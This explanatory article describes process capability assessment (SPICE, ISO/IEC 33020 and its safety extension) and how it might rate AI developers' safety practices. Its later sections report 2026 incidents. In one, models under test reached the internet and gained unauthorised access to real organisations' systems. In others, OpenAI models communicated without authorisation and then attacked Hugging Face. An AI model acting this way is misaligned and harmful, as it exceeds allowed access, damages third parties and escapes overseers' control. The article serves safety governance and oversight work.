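# Process capability assessment of AI developers' safety practices

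## What does a process capability assessment measure?

A process capability assessment measures how well an organisation carries out and manages a particular kind of work, such as analysing hazards, testing software or handling incidents. Assessors interview the people who do the work, examine its records and compare both with a published model of what the work should achieve. They rate each process on a fixed scale and use a rule to convert the ratings into a capability level from 0 to 5. The best-known family of such assessments is called SPICE, for Software Process Improvement and Capability Determination. Its rules appear in the international standard ISO/IEC 15504 and in the ISO/IEC 33000 series that replaced it.

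AI developers also run their safety work as processes. They look for hazards before a release, test for dangerous behaviour and respond when a deployed model causes harm. An outsider judging that work is in roughly the position of a software buyer in the 1980s, because it is hard to tell in advance how the product will behave in use, which is what matters most.

### Why buyers began to rate processes

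Assessment frameworks define a process by what it should accomplish, which is narrower than the ordinary sense of linked activities that turn an input into a result. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023), which the German car industry's quality centre publishes for assessing developers of vehicle electronics, gives every process a purpose and a list of outcomes, the results to expect if the process works. For example, the purpose of supplier monitoring is to track a supplier's performance against agreed commitments, and one of its four outcomes is that the customer and supplier regularly exchange agreed information. The purpose of an incident handling process at an AI developer might be to limit the harm from incidents and prevent repeats. Its outcomes might be that staff record every incident, establish the cause and confirm that the remedy works.

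Neither definition prescribes a method. VDA QMC separates a process's goals (the "what") from the methods, tools and templates a company chooses (the "how") and what a project team does with them (the "doing"). The assessment model covers only the goals, and the assessor has to judge whether a company's methods and conduct achieve them. Two developers with different incident procedures could therefore receive the same rating.

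The practice of rating suppliers this way began with the US military. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) describes a procedure that the Air Force had requested from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Software was a growing part of defence procurement, and the services needed a better way to tell which contractors could build it competently before awarding a contract, when there was no finished software to examine. The procedure was based on the premises that the quality of software depends largely on the quality of the process used to build it, and that past experience is, with some exceptions, a good predictor of future performance.

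A trained team visited each competing contractor, normally for at least three working days, and went through a list of yes-or-no questions with staff from several projects. The team could ask for documents or a demonstration to support a yes. A project reached level 2 if it answered yes to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of those marked as most important. For level 3, the team pooled the questions of levels 2 and 3 and applied the same thresholds, and so on up to level 5. The organisation's level was the average across its projects. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they had set the percentages arbitrarily, to promote consistency and objectivity. Consistency between assessors was already a concern, so they also recommended that a single team visit all the competitors and interpret everyone's answers the same way. This did not make different teams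 more consistent with each other.

### From the Capability Maturity Model to ISO/IEC 33020

The Software Engineering Institute developed this scheme into the Capability Maturity Model, which kept the idea of five levels of organisational maturity. Other assessment methods appeared alongside it, some public and some proprietary. *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model* (El-Emam and Jung, 2000) identifies the wish to bring these together under one internationally recognised framework as a prime motive for the ISO standard.

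The SPICE Project's *Software Process Assessment* (1995) records how that standard began. In June 1991 the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering approved a study of whether a standard was needed. A year later the study reported international consensus in favour. Formal work started in January 1993, and that June the subcommittee set up the SPICE project to write drafts, try them out with users and promote their adoption. User trials began in January 1995, and the project delivered nine draft documents that June. According to El-Emam and Jung, no other standardisation effort in software engineering had deliberately included an empirical evaluation of itself, and the trials were partly a response to critics who said that software standards were based on anecdote and expert opinion.

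ISO and IEC published the framework first as a technical report in 1998 and later as a full standard, which *SPICE in retrospect* (Fusani, 2007) describes as having five parts. The early versions included their own list of software processes, but the full standard supplied the scale and let users bring a list from elsewhere. This made it possible to create versions for particular industries, including cars, space and medical systems.

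The ISO/IEC 33000 series began to take over in 2015. Within it, ISO/IEC 33020 contains the scale and the levels. Its second edition, *Process measurement framework for assessment of process capability* (2019), is current, and ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed it in 2026. The automotive model adapts ISO/IEC 33020 and reproduces much of its text. A preview of the next automotive version, VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), leaves the levels, attributes and rating scale unchanged.

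### Processes on one axis, capability on the other

A 15504-type framework, meaning any assessment framework built on ISO/IEC 15504 or its successor, has two dimensions. The process dimension is a list of the kinds of work an assessor may examine. This list, called the process reference model, gives only the name, purpose and outcomes of each process. The 2023 automotive model has 32 processes, from requirements analysis to risk management. A separate extension of the standard adds processes specific to safety.

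The capability dimension is a single scale that applies to every process. A process assessment model combines this scale with the set of processes and adds indicators of the kind of evidence assessors should look for. El-Emam and Jung note that an organisation can restrict an assessment to the processes that matter for its business objectives. The assessment produces a profile for each process examined. An AI developer might be rated at level 3 for incident handling and level 1 for hazard analysis, a difference that an average across the organisation would hide.

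Six levels make up the capability dimension. To each level above 0 belong one or two process attributes, which are the properties that the assessor actually rates. The automotive model has these nine:

| Level | Process attributes | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Incomplete | None | Nothing: the process is absent or fails to achieve its purpose |
| 1, Performed | 1.1 Process performance | How far the process achieves its outcomes |
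| 2, Managed | 2.1 Performance management; 2.2 Work product management | How far staff plan, monitor and adjust the work; how far they control and maintain what it produces |
| 3, Established | 3.1 Process definition; 3.2 Process deployment | How far the organisation maintains a standard process; how far teams work by a suitable version of it |
| 4, Predictable | 4.1 Quantitative analysis; 4.2 Quantitative control | How far the organisation measures the process against numerical objectives; how far it uses the data to keep performance predictable |
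| 5, Innovating | 5.1 Process innovation; 5.2 Process innovation implementation | How far the organisation identifies better ways of working; how far it puts them into effect |

Level 1 depends only on results. A few engineers who contain every incident and trace every cause may fully achieve it, even if they have no written plan and have to work all night. At level 2, someone has planned the work. ISO/IEC lists seven results that performance management should achieve, including that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, provided resources, addressed risks to the process and ensured that the people involved are competent. Work product management covers the documents the process produces and their review and approval. For incident handling, these documents would include reports, analyses and records of the fix.

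At level 3, the developer has a standard incident process with guidance on how to adapt it, and each team follows an adapted version instead of devising its own process. At level 4, the developer uses statistics to manage the process. For example, it might record the time between the first report of an incident and its containment, establish the usual range, and look for a specific cause whenever an incident falls outside it. This requires enough incidents to establish a usual range, which a developer with two serious incidents a year would struggle to do. At level 5, the developer deliberately changes a process whose behaviour it already understands quantitatively.

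The names and exact set of attributes differ between documents, which matters when comparing ratings. ISO/IEC also has nine attributes, but it calls attribute 2.2 "documented information management", has one attribute at level 5 where the automotive model has two, and adds a third at level 3, process assurance, which the automotive model does not rate as a separate attribute. Process assurance covers objective checks that people follow the defined process, and the tracking of every departure from it until someone has dealt with it. Studies from the SPICE trials use older names. El-Emam and Jung, for example, call attribute 3.2 "process resource", while the current documents call it "process deployment".

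### How an assessor arrives at a rating

For each attribute the assessor chooses one of four ratings, the N/P/L/F scale. VDA QMC takes the scale unchanged from ISO/IEC 33020:

| Rating | Achievement of the attribute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| N, not achieved | 0 to 15% | Little or none |
| P, partially achieved | Over 15 to 50% | Some achievement, parts of it perhaps unpredictable |
| L, largely achieved | Over 50 to 85% | A systematic approach and significant achievement, with some weaknesses |
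| F, fully achieved | Over 85 to 100% | A complete and systematic approach, with no significant weaknesses |

An assessor who wants finer steps can split P at 32.5% and L at 67.5%. ISO/IEC defines a rating as a judgement of the degree of achievement, although the percentages make it look like a measurement. The scale is ordinal, so L ranks above P, but the distance between P and L need not equal that between L and F.

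Assessors start from indicators. For level 1 these include base practices, which are activities specific to one process whose performance suggests that the process achieves its outcomes. Generic practices apply to any process, and their performance suggests that it achieves the other attributes. The model also describes the information that an assessor would expect to find in the organisation's records. The evidence comes from work products and from the testimony of the people who perform or manage the process. VDA QMC warns against treating the indicators as a mandatory checklist, because the assessor has to allow for the organisation's size, field and way of working. The SPICE Project made the same allowance in 1995, noting that a team of five needs much less planning than a team of fifty, and concluded that context limits how far two profiles can be compared.

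Assessors examine instances of a process, which El-Emam and Jung define as single, identifiable occurrences about which one can gather information in a repeatable way. For incident handling, one instance could be the response to one incident. ISO/IEC allows three ways to rate a process from its instances. In the most detailed, the assessor judges every outcome in every instance and then combines the judgements. In a shorter one, the assessor judges each attribute in each instance and combines those judgements. In the third, the assessor gives a single rating across all the instances at once.

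Suppose a developer handled two incidents well and a third badly. An assessor using either of the two more detailed rating methods records the bad incident separately, while one using the least detailed method may absorb it into an overall impression. The lead assessor decides which method to use, if any, and must state the choice in the assessment report. A reader comparing two ratings should therefore check that the assessors used the same method.

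### From ratings to a level

A fixed rule converts the attribute ratings into a capability level. A process reaches a level if the assessor has rated every attribute of that level largely achieved (L) or fully achieved (F), and every attribute of all lower levels F. Level 1 requires at least L for process performance. Level 2 requires F for process performance and at least L for both level 2 attributes. The rule derives from the 1987 questionnaire, which also required a contractor to qualify at each level before an assessor would consider the next.

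Take an AI developer whose incident handling an assessor has rated on the first five attributes:

| Attribute | Rating given | Level 2 requires | Level 3 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Process performance | F | F | F |
| 2.1 Performance management | L | L or F | F |
| 2.2 Work product management | F | L or F | F |
| 3.1 Process definition | F | No minimum | L or F |
| 3.2 Process deployment | L | No minimum | L or F |

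The process is at level 2. Both of its level 3 attributes are good enough for level 3, but performance management is L where level 3 demands F. If the developer improves its planning and monitoring so that performance management rises to F, the process is at level 3, although nothing about its standard procedure has changed. Level 4 would then require process deployment to rise to F as well, and both quantitative attributes to reach at least L. (On ISO/IEC's own set of attributes, level 3 would also depend on process assurance, which this example leaves unrated.)

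A shortfall in one lower-level attribute can reduce a process's rating by several levels. If process performance were rated L and all eight other attributes F, the process would be at level 1. If process performance were rated P instead, it would be at level 0. The boundary at 85% is especially important because two assessors who rate performance management at 84% and 86% would place the incident process described above on different levels, even though they hardly disagree about the facts. Experiments can measure how often assessors differ at such boundaries.

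A level also leaves out most of what the assessor found. Nine attributes with four possible ratings each allow 262,144 different profiles, and 15,360 of them correspond to level 2. ISO/IEC therefore treats the set of profiles as the result of an assessment and the level as another way of expressing it. The profile is usually more useful for a safety question, because it shows whether a lack of planning or the lack of a company-wide standard is keeping a process at level 2.

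### What the rating is a rating of

ISO/IEC defines process capability as the "ability of a process to meet current or projected business goals". It adds that a capability level guarantees only that the organisation can perform its processes at that level, not that it will. Both statements limit what an outsider can learn about safety from a rating. An AI company may be able to handle incidents well but fail to do so under the pressure of a launch.

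The definition also leaves the goals unspecified. Attributes 2.1 to 5.2 apply to any process, including payroll, and include no safety criterion. A rating can therefore reflect safety only through the process dimension, which contains the purpose and outcomes that the reference model assigns to each process. If the purpose of incident handling is to restore service quickly, a developer can earn an F (fully achieved) on process performance by restarting a model within minutes and never asking why it went wrong. If the outcomes also required staff to find and remove the cause, the same conduct would earn a much lower rating.

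Three other kinds of evaluation are easy to confuse with a capability rating. A conformity audit checks whether an organisation meets each requirement of a standard. The SPICE Project contrasted its graded profiles with pass-or-fail audits against ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A test of a model examines the product. The tester gives the model tasks, such as requests for help with a weapon, and observes what it does under those conditions. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. A reviewer judges whether the argument holds.

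A capability rating applies to an organisation's work, which may include testing models or writing safety cases, rather than to its models. A developer whose testing process deserves level 3 may well report that its newest model failed the tests, since the process is meant to find such failures.

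## What does the safety extension ask of a developer?

A capability rating can reflect safety only through the processes on the assessor's list. The safety extension, *Information technology — Process assessment — Part 10* (ISO/IEC TS 15504-10, 2011), added three safety processes to the general lists for software and systems engineering. It was a Technical Specification, which needs a smaller majority for approval than a full International Standard. A revised version replaced it in October 2025.

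### Why the general models were not enough

According to the ISO/IEC standard, the existing assessment models did not provide "a sufficient basis" for assessing the development of complex safety-related systems, which requires specialised processes, techniques, skills and experience. Assessors needed additional processes and guidance to judge such work consistently.

Giuseppe Lami, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council who led the editing of the extension, presented it to the car industry in *ISO/IEC 15504-10 Safety Extension, Yet Another Safety Standard?* (Lami, 2011). He compared the automotive assessment model with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The model covered project management, configuration management, documentation, requirements, development and testing. It did not cover hazard analysis, safety management, safety validation or the checking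 of tools and components for safety use. A supplier could therefore earn good ratings on every process in the model without an assessor looking at its hazard analysis.

A decade earlier, the Australian defence department had met the same problem with CMMI, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, which its purchasing arm used to assess suppliers. The parts of CMMI that suppliers had to satisfy did not mention safety. The Defence Materiel Organisation's *+SAFE, V1.2* (2007) explains that a supplier could pass as adequately capable and still be poor at safety management and engineering. The department and the University of Queensland wrote the first version of +SAFE in 2001, then revised it after trial use and more than 300 review comments. It adds to CMMI a safety management area with three goals and a safety engineering area with five. A separate project was working on a joint extension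 for safety and security. The CMMI User Group's *Extending the CMMI for Safety and Security* (2002) lists three safety standards as that extension's sources, including IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems.

ISO/IEC's safety management and safety engineering processes have the same names as the two Australian areas and cover much of the same material. Both documents also state that experienced assessors can use them "with minimal support from safety domain experts", and the wording is similar enough to suggest that the ISO editors knew the Australian text.

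### The three processes

The 2011 extension defines its processes as follows:

| Process | Purpose | What the developer must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| SAF.1, Safety management | Ensure that products, services and life-cycle processes meet safety objectives | Set safety principles and criteria; define the scope of safety activities; plan and carry them out; estimate tasks and resources; establish responsibilities and reporting lines; monitor the activities and resolve safety incidents; agree safety policy and requirements for supplied products; monitor suppliers' safety work |
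| SAF.2, Safety engineering | Ensure that every engineering stage deals adequately with safety | Identify and analyse hazards; keep a hazard log; maintain a safety demonstration; define safety requirements; define and allocate safety integrity requirements; apply safety principles in development; analyse the safety impact of changes; validate the product against its safety requirements; obtain independent evaluations |
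| SAF.3, Safety qualification | Assess whether external resources are suitable for safety-related development | Develop a qualification strategy; develop and execute a plan; write the documentation; produce a report |

Much of safety management is ordinary project management applied to safety. The outcome that most influences the others is setting safety criteria, which ISO/IEC defines as the "limits of acceptable risk associated with a hazard". A regulator or customer may impose these limits, or the developer may derive them from its own analysis or policy. Two developers could therefore accept very different risks and both achieve the outcome. The base practices also include a way for staff to escalate a safety problem to managers senior enough to resolve it.

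Safety qualification covers things the project uses but did not develop, such as tools, code libraries and off-the-shelf components. ISO/IEC suggests sorting tools by the damage they could do. A compiler can put a defect into the product, a faulty test tool can hide one, and a project planning tool can do neither. To qualify a resource, the developer might rely on past experience with it, examine how its maker developed it, test it or ask for a certificate. The developer must record the exact version and configuration, and keep the records current for as long as it uses the resource.

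The extension also has tables that list what a safety context adds to each existing software and systems process. When assessing how a developer collects requirements, for instance, the assessor should check that staff also gather the information they need to identify hazards. The tables help keep assessors from overlooking safety evidence in processes that are not specifically about safety.

### From a hazard to a validated requirement

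The base practices of safety engineering form a chain. Suppose a developer is building a chat assistant that answers questions about over-the-counter medicines.

Staff first look for hazards in normal operation and in foreseeable misuse. They find that the assistant might give a parent an adult's dose for a small child. They analyse how likely this is and how severe the injury could be, evaluate the risk, and record the hazard in a log that they update throughout the product's life. They use the analysis to derive a safety requirement that the assistant must establish the patient's age before it gives a dose. Other safety requirements may come from the law, users' complaints or experience with products already in service.

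Next, the developer decides how dependable the safeguard has to be. ISO/IEC defines a safety integrity requirement as the likelihood that the system will perform its safety functions satisfactorily under stated conditions. For example, the developer might require the assistant to establish the age in 999 of every 1,000 conversations about doses. The extension doesn't give a figure. It also doesn't prescribe a method for setting one, because the right technique depends on the law, accepted good practice, the hazard and the available data.

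Staff then allocate the requirements to parts of the system. They could assign some to the model and others to a separate program that blocks any answer containing a dose if the user has not given an age. ISO/IEC mentions diversity as one design principle, which here would mean building the two safeguards differently so that a single fault cannot disable both. Finally, staff validate the finished assistant against the safety targets, using the hazard analysis to decide what to test. The assistant fails if it establishes the user's age in only 990 of 1,000 test conversations.

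The records of all this go into the safety demonstration, which is the evidence and reasoning that justify calling the product safe within the allowed limits of risk. A safety case is one way to present it. When the developer replaces the underlying model, staff must analyse what the change does to the dosage hazard and trace which safety documents it affects. Independent assessments take place at preset points, although "independent" can mean anything from a different person to a different organisation.

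An assessor can follow such a chain through the files, from the hazard analysis report to the test log, and see where a link is missing. This check won't reveal a hazard that nobody identified, because such a hazard has no requirement or test.

### What changed in 2025

The replacement, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Process assessment — Process assessment model for safety processes* (2025), has the designation ISO/IEC TS 33064. It keeps three processes but revises all of them and shortens their lists of outcomes:

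| Process | Outcomes in 2011 | Outcomes in 2025 | Main changes to the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAF.1, Safety management | 8 | 6 | No mention of carrying out the plan, estimating resources, resolving incidents or monitoring suppliers |
| SAF.2, Safety engineering | 9 | 7 | No separate outcomes for the hazard log or for safety integrity requirements |
| SAF.3, External resource qualification | 4 | 3 | One outcome for monitoring qualification and recording the results, in place of two for documentation and a report |

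Most of the missing items remain as base practices. For example, staff must still keep a hazard log, report and analyse incidents, manage them to closure and prevent further ones. But base practices are only indicators, and ISO/IEC tells assessors to select those that suit the context. A developer that left incidents unresolved plainly missed part of an outcome under the 2011 text, whereas under the 2025 text the assessor has to decide how much the same failure counts against the broader outcome of monitoring safety activities. The 2025 text cuts more from supplier monitoring. The developer must still agree on methods for monitoring a supplier's safety work, but the text drops the base practice of doing the monitoring.

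The third process was called "tool qualification" in a draft that Lami (2009) presented to the car industry in *ISO/IEC 15504*. The editors were then still voting on a separate process for off-the-shelf and reused components. The published extension covered tools and components in one process, so the new name describes its content better than the old one did.

ISO/IEC has also changed its definition of a hazard from a potential source of physical injury, or of damage to people's health, property or the environment, in 2011 to a "potential source of harm" now. This could matter for products whose failures are mostly not physical, but its reach depends on what counts as harm, which the document's own list of terms does not define. An assessor would have to consult ISO/IEC Guide 51, the source of the new hazard definition. The Defence Materiel Organisation had already explicitly included loss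 of data and economic loss among the types of harm in 2007.

The largest structural change is that the 2025 model requires assessors to rate only process performance, the attribute behind level 1. The 2011 extension assumed that they would rate capability. Under the new model, assessors can add a scale for another quality of the process, such as the capability scale in ISO/IEC 33020. An assessment could therefore conform to the new model without producing a capability level above 1.

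Timo Varkoi, a Finnish process assessor, had explored this idea while the ISO/IEC 33000 series was still in preparation. In *Safety as a Process Quality Characteristic* (2013), he argued that capability is only one quality a process can have, and proposed a scale for safety with attributes such as the dependability of the process and control over requirements. In his experience, capability levels "tend to be of low interest" to people who want to know whether a developer is controlling the risks to its safety goals. He called his attributes tentative and based them on the literature, existing standards and his own work as an assessor, so they illustrate a possible alternative but don't show that it works better. The freedom to choose a scale also makes developers harder to compare, because two assessments under the 2025 model may not have measured the same thing.

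### Consistent judgement without a safety standard

Both versions of the extension aim to enable assessors to make "consistent judgment". In the 2011 version, this judgment is about process capability or priorities for improvement, and in the 2025 version it is about process quality or the same priorities. This stated aim does not show that assessors actually agree.

ISO/IEC states that the extension is neither a safety standard nor a means of verifying compliance with one, and that reaching a capability level in its processes does not imply compliance with a standard for a particular domain. The 2025 version repeats these disclaimers. In the 2011 scope, ISO/IEC added that the extension does not provide the state of the art for developing or verifying safety-related systems. That sentence is missing from the 2025 scope, and the 2025 introduction no longer includes the promise that assessors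 need little help from safety experts.

The disclaimers make consistency harder. Because the extension is independent of any domain, it leaves the choice of engineering methods to each project. An assessor examining the medicine assistant must judge whether its hazard analysis is adequate, but the extension contains no benchmark of good practice for medical chat assistants. Two assessors could easily agree if they accepted any documented analysis. To judge the quality of the analysis, they would need knowledge from outside the extension, and their answers could differ with their expertise.

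The Defence Materiel Organisation openly acknowledged a similar limit. It preferred to call safety methods "appropriate" rather than "effective", because there was little quantitative evidence that the methods recommended in safety standards achieved their targets. "Appropriate" meant that there was a consensus in favour of the method. The organisation's appraisers also did not evaluate whether a project's decisions were correct, including a decision that the product was not safety-critical.

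### The case for the extension

Safety engineers already had their own standards, and some were wary of another. In *ISO/IEC 15504-10*, Lami, Fabbrini and Fusani (2011) tried to address this "reluctance and worry" by explaining the purpose of the extension and comparing it with existing safety standards. They made the same case in *An extension of ISO/IEC 15504 to address safety processes* (2011), with particular attention to IEC 61508.

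According to Lami's 2011 presentation, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are meant to demonstrate that an organisation can develop certain products with acceptable risk, and for that purpose they require activities in safety management, engineering and qualification. The safety extension instead turns the same three groups of activities into processes that an assessor can rate. Developers may express safety integrity requirements as safety integrity levels, the graded targets used in IEC 61508, and the base practices refer to both standards for examples of how to fit safety work into development. Unlike ISO 26262, the extension does not provide a safety life cycle, a hazard analysis method or a classification of risks, as Lami's 2009 comparison confirms.

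Evidence from one kind of examination is therefore only partly usable in the other. Lami argued that one can infer from a project's compliance with ISO 26262 that the developer performs the extension's processes and manages them to some extent, which corresponds to level 1 or 2. In 2009 he had thought that compliance would "probably not" cover level 3, which depends on a standard process across the organisation, whereas compliance concerns a single project. Conversely, level 2 ratings on the extension and the main automotive processes would support compliance with most of ISO 26262. The exceptions were development, verification and validation, where a developer might achieve the outcomes by methods other than those ISO 26262 requires.

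A high rating could not replace compliance, so Lami also had to explain why a company should work toward one. He said that higher capability makes development efficient and repeatable, lowers the risk of missing project objectives and shows where to improve. He presented no data for these benefits, which all concern how well a project runs rather than how often its product causes harm.

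## What would an assessment of an AI developer examine?

No 15504-type assessment of a developer of general-purpose AI appears to be public. The large developers publish a good deal about their safety work, including safety frameworks (their policies on severe risks), system cards (descriptions of a model and how the company tested it), risk reports and accounts of incidents. Comparing these documents with the more detailed outcomes of the 2011 safety extension gives a fair idea of what an assessor would examine. Any rating based on the documents alone is an illustration rather than a finding about a company.

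### Whose work, and which processes

The assessor first has to decide which part of the company to examine. Choosing the safety team can cause problems, because teams change. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An assessor could include everyone who analyses hazards for OpenAI's most capable models, whatever their team, and so rate the company's hazard analysis without settling the dispute.

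People also move between jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and that some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies partly on the security infrastructure of Google as a whole, so an assessor who visited only the AI laboratory would miss some of the controls.

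An assessment limited to released products would be too narrow. Anthropic has classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. These did not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Anthropic report that disclosed this gap also covers Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest Anthropic model named in the report's main analysis. An assessor who examined only released products would have no reason to ask how Anthropic had analysed Model 2's hazards.

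An assessment would naturally center on the three processes of the safety extension. It is worth adding configuration management, which the general software models already cover, because a wrongly configured test environment can be as dangerous as a badly designed one.

### What counts as one instance

Assessors rate a process by examining instances of it, and developers divide their safety work differently. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Staff check for such increases after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. The company may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

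OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period to 15 July and includes a section on the review before internal deployment.

One instance of hazard analysis could therefore be a new model at Google, a change of stage at OpenAI, and a review or a reporting period at Anthropic. To compare the three, an assessor would need a unit that all of them have, such as one model followed from the start of training to external release, or to the decision not to release it. Other processes need other units. A training run suits the controls on training, and one tester's work on one model is probably the best unit for monitoring outside testers.

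### From safety outcomes to current practice

Most of the main safety outcomes have a recognisable counterpart at the developers, although the match is often loose:

| Safety outcome or practice | Nearest current practice | Example | What an assessor would still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria (SAF.1) | Capability thresholds | Google DeepMind defines capabilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards | How much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place? |
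| Hazard analysis (SAF.2) | Risk assessment before release | Google DeepMind tests models against scenarios for each risk area | Did staff look for hazards outside those areas? |
| Safety demonstration (SAF.2) | System cards, risk reports and safety cases | Anthropic builds its argument about misalignment on eight numbered claims | Does the evidence, including the redacted part, support the claims? |
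| Supplier monitoring (SAF.1) | Rules and checks for outside testers | Anthropic asks testers to verify that a test environment is isolated | Does anyone at the developer check that they did? |
| Escalation (SAF.1) | The power to stop a training run or a test | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | How does a warning reach someone with that power? |

The first match is the loosest, because safety criteria are limits of acceptable risk, whereas a capability threshold marks the point at which a developer needs more safeguards. Google DeepMind decides separately whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and what incidents have happened before. It also considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little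 risk. For misuse, it requires this judgement about safeguards only for external deployment. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. An assessor can confirm that such criteria exist, but would have to read the records of the company's decisions to learn what level of risk it accepts.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is a fairly concrete threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) applies it to a model that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company gave the same rating to a specialised model, which it released to a small group of vetted customers. For each release, an assessor would look for records of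 which safeguards the rating triggered and who accepted the remaining risk.

Even assessors with good access can find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used extensive non-public data to examine Anthropic's claims about AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

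The thresholds also change. Anthropic's August report updates two of them, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds, in the same month. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions of its policy between May 2024 and April 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in a young field, but an assessor has to rate each instance against the version in force at the time.

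Safety frameworks are weak evidence of performance because they record what a company intends to do. They are more useful for assessing the level 3 attribute on process definition than for level 1. Many of the commitments are also conditional. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate", and OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. An assessor cannot tell from such wording whether the step took place for a particular model. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes the related criticism that the new governance section is thin and the policy still depends on internal judgement.

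The safety demonstration more closely matches what developers already do. Anthropic's August report contains claims with supporting arguments, a list of limitations and an appendix on monitoring. Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. ISO/IEC asks developers to establish and maintain the demonstration, so an assessor would check whether staff revise the argument when new evidence contradicts it.

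The public evidence on escalation is mostly about the ability to stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, describes a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It also reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access in September. Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month in April. Later in the year, it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

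These examples show managers using their power to stop work, but the ISO/IEC practice concerns how a problem reaches those managers. A fast way to stop work is of little use if nobody reports the problem. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team noticed its models' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate its significance. The models attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic has described a smaller failure of the same kind, in which its automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments and human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

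### Supplier monitoring worked through

Outside organisations do two kinds of work for AI developers, and some do both. The safety extension puts the two kinds in different processes. A company that builds or runs tests is a supplier, so the developer has to agree safety requirements with it and monitor its safety activities. An organisation that reviews the developer's own claims is an independent evaluator, whose work belongs under safety engineering. The distinction matters because a developer should check a supplier's safety controls but should not steer an evaluator's conclusions.

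Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need the company's approval to publish. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, does not need that approval. But independent evaluators can work from very different amounts of evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based solely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR's team on automated research received internal data from the company over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions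 limited how precisely that team could publish its estimates.

The 2026 incidents concern suppliers. In July Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three occurred in or through test environments from one outside partner, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed some. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by Irregular. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

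Three of the eight outcomes of safety management bear directly on these events.

**Agreement on safety requirements (outcome 7).** Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The two companies therefore lacked a shared understanding of the condition that the safety of the tests depended on. ISO/IEC lists contracts and other agreements among the inputs to this process. An assessor would ask for the contract, the specification of the environment and any messages about network access, to find out whether the requirement was missing, ambiguous or ignored.

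In August, Anthropic wrote down its requirements for outside testers who run cybersecurity tests. By default, they should use a hardened environment without internet access and verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor runs live so they can stop any that exceed the permitted scope. The UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident in a test where the model had internet access by design, so a rule against internet access would not have been enough. For such tests, Anthropic will work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

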